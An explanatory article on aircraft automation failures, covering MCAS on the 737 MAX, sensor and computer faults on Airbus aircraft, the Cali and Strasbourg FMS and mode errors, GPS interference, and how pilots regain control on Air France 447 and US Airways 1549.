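MCAS had already caused one near-crash and then a crash. On October 28, 2018, the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew a 737 MAX from Bali to Jakarta with a secondhand angle-of-attack sensor that mechanics had just fitted on the left side. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The stall warning sounded from takeoff, and MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up.

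The captain saw the trim moving without any command from the crew and switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who had no flying duties, may have helped. The captain's log entry reported that the speed and height readings disagreed but left out the stall warning and the trim problem, and the airline sent the aircraft out again the next morning.

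On that flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switch while the first officer searched the handbook. He kept control for several minutes, then handed over to the first officer, who pressed the switch more briefly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so neither crew had heard of it.

The Ethiopian crew knew more than either Lion Air crew and switched off the electric trim 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. The same switches had worked for the first Lion Air crew but not for the Ethiopian crew because the stabilizer was in a different position. The first Lion Air crew's aircraft seems to have been closer to trim, so they could still turn the trim wheel by hand. The captain of the second Lion Air flight never used the switches, but he stayed in the air longer than the Ethiopian crew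 because he kept reversing MCAS's inputs.

### The four-second pilot and the redesign

In its safety analysis, Boeing had considered MCAS activating by mistake. It assumed that a pilot would take about a second to recognize the problem and three to react, which US guidance allowed, and would then use the column, the thumb switch and, if necessary, the cutout switches. Boeing therefore rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and a single sensor seemed good enough.

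Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds. In that time MCAS moves the stabilizer about 1.1 units, which is annoying but manageable. The Ethiopian captain pulled on the column straight away, but he first trimmed against MCAS about 14 seconds after it started, when the stabilizer had already moved 2.5 units, and he held that input for two seconds. The assumption had mattered less in the early design, which could move the stabilizer only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016.

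Boeing's four-second assumption about pilot response considered only one fault at a time. Its simulator tests moved the stabilizer but did not reproduce the false angle-of-attack reading behind that movement, or the column shaking and the speed and altitude alerts that the reading also triggered. The Ethiopian report lists the failure to assess these combined effects among the contributing factors. A separate software error prevented the Ethiopian aircraft from displaying "AOA DISAGREE", an alert that would have pointed to the angle-of-attack vanes.

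Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The new MCAS reads both angle-of-attack vanes and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each real rise in the angle, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. Airlines must also train pilots for the failure in a simulator.

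The new rule would have kept MCAS off on all three flights, since the vanes differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and by at least 49 degrees on the Ethiopian one. It would not have stopped the false stall warning, because each side's warning still depends on that side's vane. European and Canadian regulators therefore let crews pull a circuit breaker to silence it. Europe's regulator also got Boeing to commit to adding a third angle-of-attack value, calculated from other measurements.

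### Three readings on the Airbus A330

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its software pushed the nose down, even though the aircraft had three sources of flight data. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, traces the event to one of the three units that process air and motion data, which began sending short bursts of wrong values. In many of these bursts, the unit had labeled the value of one measurement as another, so an altitude, for example, could arrive marked as an angle of attack. The unit marked the false air data as valid, and none of its self-tests checked for this kind of error.

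The flight control computers compared the three angles and normally used the average of the first two rather than the middle value. This was probably because those two vanes sit on opposite sides of the nose, so averaging cancels the error when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. If the first or second angle differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds, then went back to the average.

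The table shows, with rounded angles, how a second spike got through.

| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2°, the average of units 1 and 2 |
| First spike | 50° | 2° | 2° | 2°, the remembered value |
| Spike over, within the 1.2 seconds | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2°, the remembered value |
| Second spike, as the 1.2 seconds end | 50° | 2° | 2° | 26°, the average of units 1 and 2 |

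An A330 would be stalled at 26 degrees, so the flight envelope protection commanded the nose down. A single spike did no harm, and a lasting error would have made the computers reject the unit. Only a short spike followed by another at the right moment passed through the filter.

The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft pitched to about 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts unfastened.

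The crew climbed back to 37,000 feet and started working through a long list of failure messages, most of them false. Less than three minutes after the first drop, the aircraft dropped again, losing about 400 feet. The pilots could not tell what was causing the drops, and the faulty unit would keep malfunctioning until someone switched it off and on again. Expecting more drops, they diverted to Learmonth on the coast of Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first drop. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

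Investigators never found what set off the fault. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault and interference from a nearby naval radio station, and thought each unlikely. It was possible that a high-energy particle from space had hit a chip, but there wasn't enough evidence to confirm it. The fault had appeared three times in 128 million hours of the unit's operation, and had caused a pitch-down only once in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. That rate was within the certification limits for a failure of this severity.

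Airbus rewrote the software so that one faulty unit can no longer affect the angle the computers use, according to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011). The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the old flaw could have caused a worse outcome. The aircraft was also seven miles up, and the nose-down command ended by itself, while on the 737 MAX each nose-down movement stayed until a pilot reversed it.

### A fault inside the computer

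On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. According to the first official US account, in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the nose dropped for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The autopilot stayed engaged, and the crew diverted to Tampa. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports the NTSB's preliminary findings from January 2026 that the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, yet 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. The suddenness of the movement causes the injuries, so altitude loss is a poor measure of harm.

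No one has reported a sensor fault. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), technicians traced the movement to one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The second ELAC normally moves the elevators, and the first takes over if it fails.

On November 28, Airbus said a preliminary analysis had found that "intense solar radiation" might have caused the malfunction, as FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports. A high-energy particle can change a number stored in a computer without damaging the computer. The remedy was to replace the ELAC version in use, L104, with the earlier L103+, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

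European and US regulators made the change mandatory almost immediately. It affected about 6,000 aircraft worldwide, and the FAA's order covered about 545 of them. Most needed only a software change that takes a few hours, so American and Delta finished quickly, but JetBlue had to ground a significant number of aircraft at first.

The first notification also said that the drop probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other. Outside experts disagree about whether radiation or this switchover was the root cause, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, and allege that the airline already knew of a recurring autopilot glitch.

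The two explanations may describe the same event, in which corrupted data made one computer fail and the elevators moved before the other took control. Going back to an older version is consistent with either explanation, because it shows only that Airbus suspects something in L104. The NTSB's investigation has reached the factual stage, and the agency appears not to have published a probable cause.

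### What extra sensors cannot fix

Redundancy works well against a single vane breaking, the kind of failure that brought down Flight 302. Comparing the broken vane's readings with those from the vane on the other side would have been enough to catch the fault.

Comparing sensors works much less well when one cause affects several of them. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze at the same angle as it climbed away from Bilbao. The computers used the two matching readings and rejected the third, which was correct. The envelope protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew leveled it. They kept pulling back on the stick until, with advice from engineers on the ground, they disabled the protection by switching off part of the air data system. Six years earlier, water had frozen in two vanes of an A320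 on a test flight near Perpignan, France, and stuck them at a low angle. The protection therefore did not work when the crew deliberately flew slowly to test it, and the aircraft crashed, killing all seven people on board. Ice also blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

More sensors would not have helped Qantas or JetBlue. The Qantas A330 had two good readings, but its software had a flaw in how it combined them with the bad one. A second computer running identical software has the same flaws, and an update can put them on thousands of aircraft at once.

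A different kind of measurement gives better protection against a shared cause. In steady flight with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly

α = θ − γ,

where θ is how far the nose points above the horizon and γ is the angle at which the aircraft is climbing. When the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, the nose was 2.5 degrees up, and the aircraft was climbing at 350 feet per minute at a true speed of around 380 knots, which makes γ about half a degree. The angle of attack was therefore about 2 degrees, while the left vane was reading around 50 or more. Rising or sinking air upsets this estimate, but a steady downdraft of 1,000 feet per minute would change it by only about 1.5 degrees at that speed.

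A bird strike or ice on a vane could not have affected that calculation, because the pitch data and most of the climb data come from motion sensors inside the aircraft. But on the A330, the same unit processed both the air data and the motion data, and on Flight 72 it corrupted both. The check therefore has to run on a separate unit, and if its result differs from the vane readings, someone still has to fly the aircraft while the protection is off.

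## Wrong routes from the flight management system

On the 737 MAX, software acted on a false measurement, but an aircraft can also fly into a mountain while every sensor and computer on board is working. This happened on Air Inter Flight 148 in 1992 and American Airlines Flight 965 in 1995, when the autopilot accurately followed the wrong settings. False satellite signals can have a similar effect even when the route is correct, because the flight management system (FMS) then steers based on the wrong position.

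### From a typed name to a turn

To change the route, a pilot types the short name of a waypoint, such as a radio beacon, on a cockpit keyboard. The flight management system (FMS) looks up the name in a database of each point's latitude and longitude. On the Boeing 757, if several points share the name, the FMS lists them with the nearest first and the pilot picks one. The proposed route appears on the map as a white dashed line. When the pilot presses the EXEC key, the line turns solid magenta, and an autopilot following the FMS turns the aircraft toward the new point. The computer took no more than about two seconds to carry out such a change in tests described in Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the Colombian investigation of Flight 965.

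No step in that sequence tests whether the route is sensible. A pilot can compare the coordinates in the list with those on the chart, or see where the dashed line points. American Airlines also required its pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before pressing EXEC. These safeguards all depend on a pilot having a few seconds to spare, so they are likely to fail together.

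### American Airlines Flight 965

On December 20, 1995, a Boeing 757 carrying 163 people from Miami to Cali was running about two hours late. The captain wanted to make up time so that the flight attendants would get their required rest. He had flown into Cali 13 times, but the first officer, who was at the controls, had never been there. The airport lies in a long valley between mountains that rise to 14,000 feet, and the controller had no radar.

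The crew had planned to fly past the airport and land from the south. The controller then offered a straight-in landing from the north, on an arrival route that began at a beacon called Tulua. The table combines the Colombian report with the timeline in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-96-90 through -106* (1996).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:35:28 | Captain says he has entered a direct route to the Cali beacon, which removes Tulua from the displayed route |
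| 21:36:38 | Pilots agree, in a four-second exchange, to land from the north |
| 21:37:29 | Captain asks to fly direct to a beacon called Rozo; the controller agrees, but still wants a report at Tulua |
| 21:37:43 | Aircraft passes Tulua and begins a left turn while descending |
| 21:38:49 | First officer asks where they are |
| 21:39:21 | Left turn ends with the aircraft heading east; first officer turns right |
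| 21:40:01 | Captain asks whether to go to Tulua, which is already behind them |
| 21:41:15 | Ground proximity warning sounds |
| 21:41:28 | Recording ends |

The approach chart used the letter R for Rozo, a beacon just short of the runway. One of the pilots, it is not known which, entered R in the FMS, which listed 12 beacons but not Rozo. The pilot selected the first beacon on the list, a reasonable guess when the nearest is listed first, but it was Romeo, in Bogotá.

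According to coordinates that investigators recovered from the computer, Rozo was about 31 nautical miles from Tulua and almost straight ahead, while Romeo was about 130 miles away and some 120 degrees to the left. In a simulator, entering R produced a dashed line that ran off the side of the map. A glance at the map would probably have revealed the mistake, but neither pilot mentioned it, and one of them pressed EXEC.

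The wrong turn alone did not cause the crash, because the crew also kept descending during the turn and the correction. They noticed they were off course and turned back toward the runway's extended centerline, but by then there were mountains between the aircraft and the valley. Leveling off while they worked out their position might have saved them, but neither pilot suggested it.

When the warning sounded, the first officer added full power and raised the nose within about two seconds. The aircraft climbed 436 feet from its lowest point before it hit trees near the top of a ridge, and 159 people died. The speedbrakes, wing panels that add drag, were still out from the descent, and on the 757 they stay out at full power until a pilot retracts them. The NTSB estimated that retracting them one second into the climb would have put the aircraft 150 feet higher at impact, and that a perfectly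 flown climb with the speedbrakes in would have added 300 feet. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, the aircraft struck about 100 feet below the ridgeline, so it might have cleared the mountain with the speedbrakes retracted, but investigators could not be certain.

### Names, maps and 65 seconds

Colombia had given the Rozo and Romeo beacons the same letter and radio frequency. The company that compiled the database could not store two beacons under one name, so it gave R to the one near the larger city and filed the other under its full name, ROZO. The same company printed the approach chart, which still showed Rozo as R. Aeronautica Civil found that the pilots did not know of the difference. The NTSB counted 28 beacons outside the United States known only as R.

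The name of the arrival may have misled them as well. International practice is to name an arrival after the point where it begins, but the "Rozo 1" arrival began at Tulua and took its name from a beacon near its end. The captain's request to fly direct to Rozo "and then do the Rozo arrival" makes sense only if he thought Rozo came first.

The map made it harder to recover from the error. When the captain entered a direct route to Cali, the FMS deleted every point in between, including the one the controller wanted him to report passing. The map did not show beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them, and it did not show mountains. Boeing had already developed software that kept the intermediate points, but this aircraft did not have it.

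The crew also had only 65 seconds between agreeing to fly the new arrival and passing Tulua, where it began. In that time they had to find and read a new chart, enter the approach in the computer, check it, and descend much faster than planned. The controller told investigators that the captain's requests made no sense to him, and that he would have said so if they had shared a language.

Aeronautica Civil gave the probable cause as the crew's poor planning, their failure to abandon the approach when they were confused, and their failure to revert to basic radio navigation. It listed the naming and the deleted waypoints as contributing factors. This seems fair but incomplete. Either pilot could have abandoned the approach, but American had trained more than 95 percent of its pilots, probably including these two, on a very similar accident, in which a Thai Airways crew hit a mountain near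 Kathmandu in 1992 while struggling with the FMS. Better design would have helped where training evidently did not, because a computer that listed Rozo under the name on the chart would have removed this source of confusion even for a hurried crew.

### Air Inter Flight 148

A late change of approach also preceded the crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg, France, on January 20, 1992. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) records that 87 of the 96 people on board died and the captain had 162 hours on the type. The crew had wanted to approach from the other direction but gave up that plan when the controller warned of a delay. The controller's headings then meant they had to line up with the runway, lower the wheels and flaps, and begin the descent almost at once.

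The error was in the autopilot's mode rather than the route. The A320's autopilot panel had one knob and one display window for two descent modes, and a button switched between them. In one mode the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in the other a rate in feet per minute. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* explains that a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

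The descent rate for a given angle is approximately

rate in feet per minute = 101 × speed in knots × tan(angle).

At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is a little over 800 feet per minute, about what the approach required. The aircraft descended four times as fast. It lost about 2,400 feet in roughly two nautical miles, a path of about 11 degrees, and hit the mountain at 2,620 feet. According to the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, it should have been at 4,300 feet there.

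The captain had mentioned 3.3 degrees when he briefed the approach, which is strong circumstantial evidence that he set the right digits in the wrong mode. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls a mistake over the mode or the number "quite probable" and a fault in the panel "very improbable". Eight months after the crash, a fault in an A320 panel did alter a selected value on its way to the autopilot, but investigators thought such a fault very unlikely to explain the accident.

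The crew had other clues. The nose was unusually low, the speed was rising, and the panel showed the active mode beside the number. But the two pilots had never flown together and hardly spoke. They skipped many required callouts and concentrated on lining up with the runway. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it. The aircraft hit the ground about 15 seconds later.

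The display later changed to show all four digits, so the same mistake would now appear as "-3300". The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) went further, asking regulators to consider likely human errors when certifying cockpits. The A320 already displayed the active mode, as the rules required, but the crew apparently missed it.

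Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning to its A320s. French trials in 1975 had produced many false alarms, and France had declined to make the equipment compulsory. US airlines had accepted the false alarms. According to the FAA, controllable aircraft crashed into the ground an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before the US requirement took effect in 1975, and no more than twice in any year afterwards. Other improvements may have contributed, but the difference is large enough that the French decision looks like a mistake.

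A monitor that only compared an aircraft's path with its commanded path would have detected no error on either flight. To catch these errors, software has to compare the command with something else, such as the terrain ahead or the crew's intended runway. Descending at 11 degrees, the Air Inter aircraft would have hit the ground miles short of the runway even over flat land.

### When the aircraft is not where the computer puts it

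The Cali crash led regulators to require terrain warning systems that look ahead. The older equipment relied mainly on the height above the ground directly below, and it gave Flight 965 about 13 seconds of warning. The newer systems take the aircraft's position from GPS or the FMS and compare its path with a stored terrain map. They can warn the crew when a wrong command sends the aircraft toward terrain, but only if the position is correct.

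Two kinds of interference can corrupt the position calculated by the flight management system (FMS). Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals, and the crew usually notice at once because equipment stops working. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver calculates a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. An FMS commonly combines satellite positions with those from its inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own movements but drift over time. If it accepts the false signal, the combined position becomes wrong. The autopilot then flies the aircraft some distance to one side of its planned route, while the display shows it exactly on the magenta line that marks that route.

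A false position above a mountain may make the terrain warning system call "pull up" over the sea, and a false position above the sea may keep it silent as the aircraft approaches a mountain. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists both effects and also found that satellite receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover. According to *GNSS Spoofing and Jamming* (2024), from CANSO, the organization of air traffic service providers, crews have been switching the terrain warning off to stop the false alarms. This leaves them without a terrain warning, as on the Air Inter flight, and for much the same reason.

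The figures measure different things, so they do not add up to a single total.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights, 2021 | 28.1 |
| The same, 2023 | 39.9 |
| The same, 2024 | 56.1 |
| The same, 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |
| Spoofing incidents counted by the European regulator, 2025 | about 6,000 |
| Airspace regions the European regulator listed as affected, week to November 25, 2026 | 43 |

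The first four figures come from IATA, which takes them from aircraft data rather than pilots' reports. The spoofing count comes from the RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which cites an Aviation Week article. A quarter of those incidents happened during approach, when an aircraft has little height to spare. The last figure comes from EASA (2026), the European regulator, whose list includes Ankara, Yangon, Warsaw and Cairo.

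Reported jamming rose by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025 and reported spoofing by 193 percent, while the recorded rate of signal loss rose by 43 percent, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Some of the growth in reports may therefore come from crews who have learned to recognize the problem. But the loss rate could equally understate spoofing, since a receiver that accepts a false signal does not record a loss.

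### The King Air in New Mexico

On May 14, 2026, a Beechcraft King Air C90 air ambulance crashed in the Capitan Mountains of New Mexico during scheduled military GPS jamming, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The NTSB's preliminary report gives the sequence of events but no cause.

The aircraft left Roswell at about 23:52 to collect a patient in Ruidoso. The crew's briefing included a notice of the jamming. About eight minutes after takeoff, the controller told them they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that they were correcting it, had lost GPS, and would need a heading. The controller gave them headings and asked for the jamming to stop. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, but a separate tracking device on the King Air recorded GPS positions for the whole flight.

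Aircraft tracking signals returned to normal at 00:07:34. A minute later the crew reported seeing Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach, in which pilots navigate by what they can see. The night was clear but moonless, and mountains rising to 10,201 feet lay between the aircraft and the airport. At about 00:10, air traffic control told the military it could resume jamming. The aircraft descended toward the airport, began to climb in the last 40 seconds or so, and hit the mountainside at about 9,950 feet.

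The weather station at Ruidoso was also out of service. Neither of the airport's instrument approaches, including the one that uses a ground-based radio beam, is authorized without the station's local pressure setting, according to AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in Fatal King Air Crash* (2026). The NTSB has not linked the jamming, the weather station or any other factor to the crash.

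### An emergency system that depends on GPS

Emergency autoland relies on satellite guidance, which IATA lists among the functions that interference can remove. No case of an autoland flight in a jammed area seems to be public, so the effects can only be inferred. If the signal disappeared, the system could presumably keep the aircraft level and under control but would have no precise path to a runway. The aircraft might run out of fuel before the signal returned. A counterfeit signal could be worse, because the system might fly a steady approach to a point where there is no runway.

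EASA and IATA advise pilots to check their position against ground beacons, ask controllers for headings, and use approaches that do not need satellites. The King Air crew got headings within seconds of asking. A passenger in an autoland aircraft may not know that anything is wrong, and a controller cannot redirect the system. Controllers may also see the aircraft in the wrong place, because it broadcasts the position its own receiver calculates. Where they have radar, they can check that position independently.

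Most autoland aircraft fly far from the conflict zones where GPS interference is worst, but it can happen elsewhere too. According to the notice for the New Mexico jamming, GPS might be unavailable up to 210 nautical miles away at 50 feet above the ground, low enough to affect a landing. After an engine failure, a planner that scores runways from a false position would draw the glide footprint around the wrong point, and an aircraft with three minutes left in the air cannot wait half an hour for a receiver to recover.

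Software can catch crude spoofing by itself. To find it, EASA searches tracking data for pairs of positions that an aircraft could not have flown between in the time available. An onboard computer could apply the same test using its inertial sensors. A false position that drifts slowly from the true one would be harder to detect. A runway's radio beam gives a more independent check, but only at airports that have one.

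The designer also has to decide what the system does when its sources disagree. If the pilot is healthy, the system can hand the problem to them. If the pilot is unconscious, failing to land because its position is uncertain could kill the people the system is meant to save, so it needs a second way to find a runway.

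## How pilots take control back

A healthy pilot can rescue an aircraft from a problem the software can't solve, but needs time to notice that something is wrong, understand it, disconnect any automation that is making it worse, and fly the aircraft by hand. The table gives times from four flights. Each is measured from a different event, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Step | Flight and event | Time taken |
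|---|---|---|
| Noticing | US Airways 1549: captain says both engines are slowing | 4 seconds after the birds hit |
| Understanding | Air France 447: a pilot says they have lost the speed readings | 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected |
| Understanding | Air France 447: crew recognize the stall | Never |
| Disconnecting | Cirrus SF50 in Indiana: pilot presses the disconnect button | About 26 seconds after the parachute mode engaged |
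| Disconnecting | Ethiopian 302: crew switch off the electric trim | 38 seconds after the first nose-down command |
| Flying by hand | US Airways 1549: captain takes the controls | 12 seconds after the birds hit |

Pressing a button or moving a switch takes about a second. The pilots in Indiana and Ethiopia took much longer because they first had to work out which system was moving their aircraft. On Air France 447, however, the automation disconnected itself, so the pilots were flying by hand before they understood why.

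### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at night over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes that measure airspeed, according to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected. The flight control computers also switched to alternate law, a reduced set of rules that in this case removed the protection against stalling.

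The airspeed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the crew had kept the nose near its earlier position, about 2.5 degrees above the horizon, with normal cruise power, the aircraft would have flown on much as before. Instead, the copilot flying from the right seat pulled back on his stick. The nose rose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

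| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Copilot in the right seat takes the controls |
| 0:05 | Stall warning sounds briefly |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | Left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 0:46 | Stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1:00 | Right speed display is correct again, at 185 knots; the aircraft is near its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
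| 1:32 | The other copilot takes control, and the first takes it back almost at once |
| 1:37 | Captain returns; the aircraft is at about 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 1:57 | Copilot flying says he has no more displays |
| About 2:12 | He lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 3:42 | Both copilots move their sticks at the same time |
| 4:23 | Aircraft hits the sea |

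The climb used up the speed the aircraft needed to stay in the air. If an aircraft climbs a height h without gaining energy from its engines, its speed falls from V₁ to

V₂ = √(V₁² − 2gh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The A330 was flying at a true speed of about 460 knots. A climb of 3,000 feet reduces that to about 380. Because the air is thinner higher up, the speed shown to the pilots falls further in proportion, from about 275 knots to a little over 200. The display read 185, so drag probably accounts for most of the remaining difference.

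The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and impact, but much less time in which recovery would have been easy. The continuous stall warning began after 46 seconds, and the aircraft was outside its flight envelope within about a minute. Lowering the nose at that point would still have recovered it. After two minutes, the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and the BEA judged that only a very determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

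### Why nobody recognized the stall

The pilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but their warning screen did not show why. The computers had detected sudden drops in several speed measurements and responded by disconnecting systems and changing the control rules. The screen listed these consequences but displayed no message about unreliable airspeed. The copilot who was not flying read the messages aloud in no clear order, and neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

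The same copilot saw that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The copilot flying agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. An Airbus sidestick is small and sits by the pilot's outer hand, so at night, in cloud, one pilot can hardly see what the other is doing with it. The copilot in the left seat then switched the source of his colleague's speed data, evidently trying to help. The original source was about to recover, so the switch left the wrong speed on that display for longer.

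The stall warning was loud, but the crew had reasons to doubt it. It had already sounded briefly when the airspeed readings failed, and almost every crew that BEA studied in similar incidents had found such warnings surprising and irrelevant. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The copilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He later said he had the impression they "have speed", reduced power to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have believed that an Airbus could not stall, which is true only while its stall protection is working. BEA had to infer much of this, because neither copilot mentioned a stall.

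One of two design features that made the situation worse was the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show which way to steer to hold a selected path. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then came back automatically, set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The copilot may have followed them, and BEA questioned whether they should return automatically. Under the unreliable-airspeed procedure, pilots are supposed to switch them off.

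The stall warning had a worse flaw. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, in the deepest part of the stall, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

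The captain returned to find the aircraft at about the altitude he had left it, with the nose up, the engines near full power and two colleagues who told him they had lost control. He never identified the stall either. He had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he hadn't seen the previous minute and a half and had no time to ask about it. A remote pilot who took over an aircraft during an emergency would be in much the same position.

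### Crew or company

The BEA listed the causes as a chain, from the inconsistent airspeed readings through the copilot's inappropriate inputs to the crew's failure to diagnose the stall. Its task was to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. Much later, in 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding that the companies had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash.

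On May 21, 2026, the Paris appeal court reversed that decision and fined each company 225,000 euros, the maximum. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the judges found the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". They held that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines' crews properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for it. The presiding judge said "nothing can be held against" the pilots. Both companies said they would appeal (AP, *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing*, 2026), so the conviction is not final.

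The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the flight data, which show the copilot pulling the nose up for most of the first minute and continuing through the stall warning. But the court was right that the crew's preparation was poor. Air France had trained all three pilots for unreliable airspeed in the months before the crash, in a session with none of the warning messages that appeared over the Atlantic. The copilots had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, knowing a stall was coming. The margin before a stall is much wider at that height than in cruise, where the warning on Flight 447 began at an angle of attack of only about 6 degrees.

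### The last 150 feet of Flight 1549

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had full authority over the controls but no automatic stall protection. That protection was still working when Captain Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River, and it limited how far he could raise the aircraft's nose.

Just before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose to increase lift and slow the descent, a maneuver called the flare. Sullenberger had little speed left for the flare. The lowest selectable speed with the flaps partly extended was about 145 knots, and he flew the last 200 feet at 15 to 19 knots below that. An Airbus simulation showed that the angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down to the water.

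He began pulling back steadily at about 100 feet and held the stick fully back for the last two seconds before touchdown. The protection damped his commands, and the aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack between 13 and 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 degrees for its weight and flap setting.

The landing was much harder than Airbus had assumed when it certified the A320 for ditching, as these figures from the NTSB show.

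| | Certification | Flight 1549 |
|---|---|---|
| Nose above the horizon | 11 degrees | 9.5 degrees |
| Speed | 118 knots | 125 knots |
| Descent rate | 3.5 feet per second | 12.5 feet per second |
| Average water pressure on the fuselage | 7.3 psi | 15.1 psi |

As a rough estimate, if the protection had allowed another 3.5 degrees, lift would have increased by perhaps 10 percent, or a tenth of g. Over the two seconds that the stick was fully back, the extra lift would have slowed the descent by about 6 feet per second. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because the nose takes time to rise. Even with the full reduction, the aircraft would have come down at nearly twice the certified rate. Low speed was the bigger problem, and the NTSB names it as a factor in the hard touchdown and the damage to the fuselage.

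The protection also prevented a far worse outcome by letting a captain under extreme stress pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how far was safe. He was flying too slowly and close to the water, and without the protection, pulling that far could have stalled the aircraft. A wing could then have dropped, and the aircraft might have broken up.

Captain Chesley Sullenberger may not have known how slow US Airways Flight 1549 was flying as it descended toward the Hudson River. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground proximity warnings take priority over it, and 15 of those sounded in the last 300 feet. Ten seconds after the bird strike, he had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, although the checklist put that step much later and the crew never reached it. According to the NTSB, if he had not started it, the aircraft would have lost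 its normal control rules and, with them, its stall protection.

Airbus's training did not cover how the protection could weaken pilots' commands in this way. The NTSB asked the FAA to require Airbus operators to teach pilots about the features of this mode "that can affect the pitch response of the airplane". This training would help pilots carry more speed into the flare, which is the only remedy because they cannot change the protection at 50 feet.

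### Hard limits and soft limits

In normal operation, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits that prevent a pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g with the flaps up. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits, which a pilot can override with extra force. The control wheel pushes back past about 35 degrees of bank, and the column becomes harder to pull when the aircraft gets too slow.

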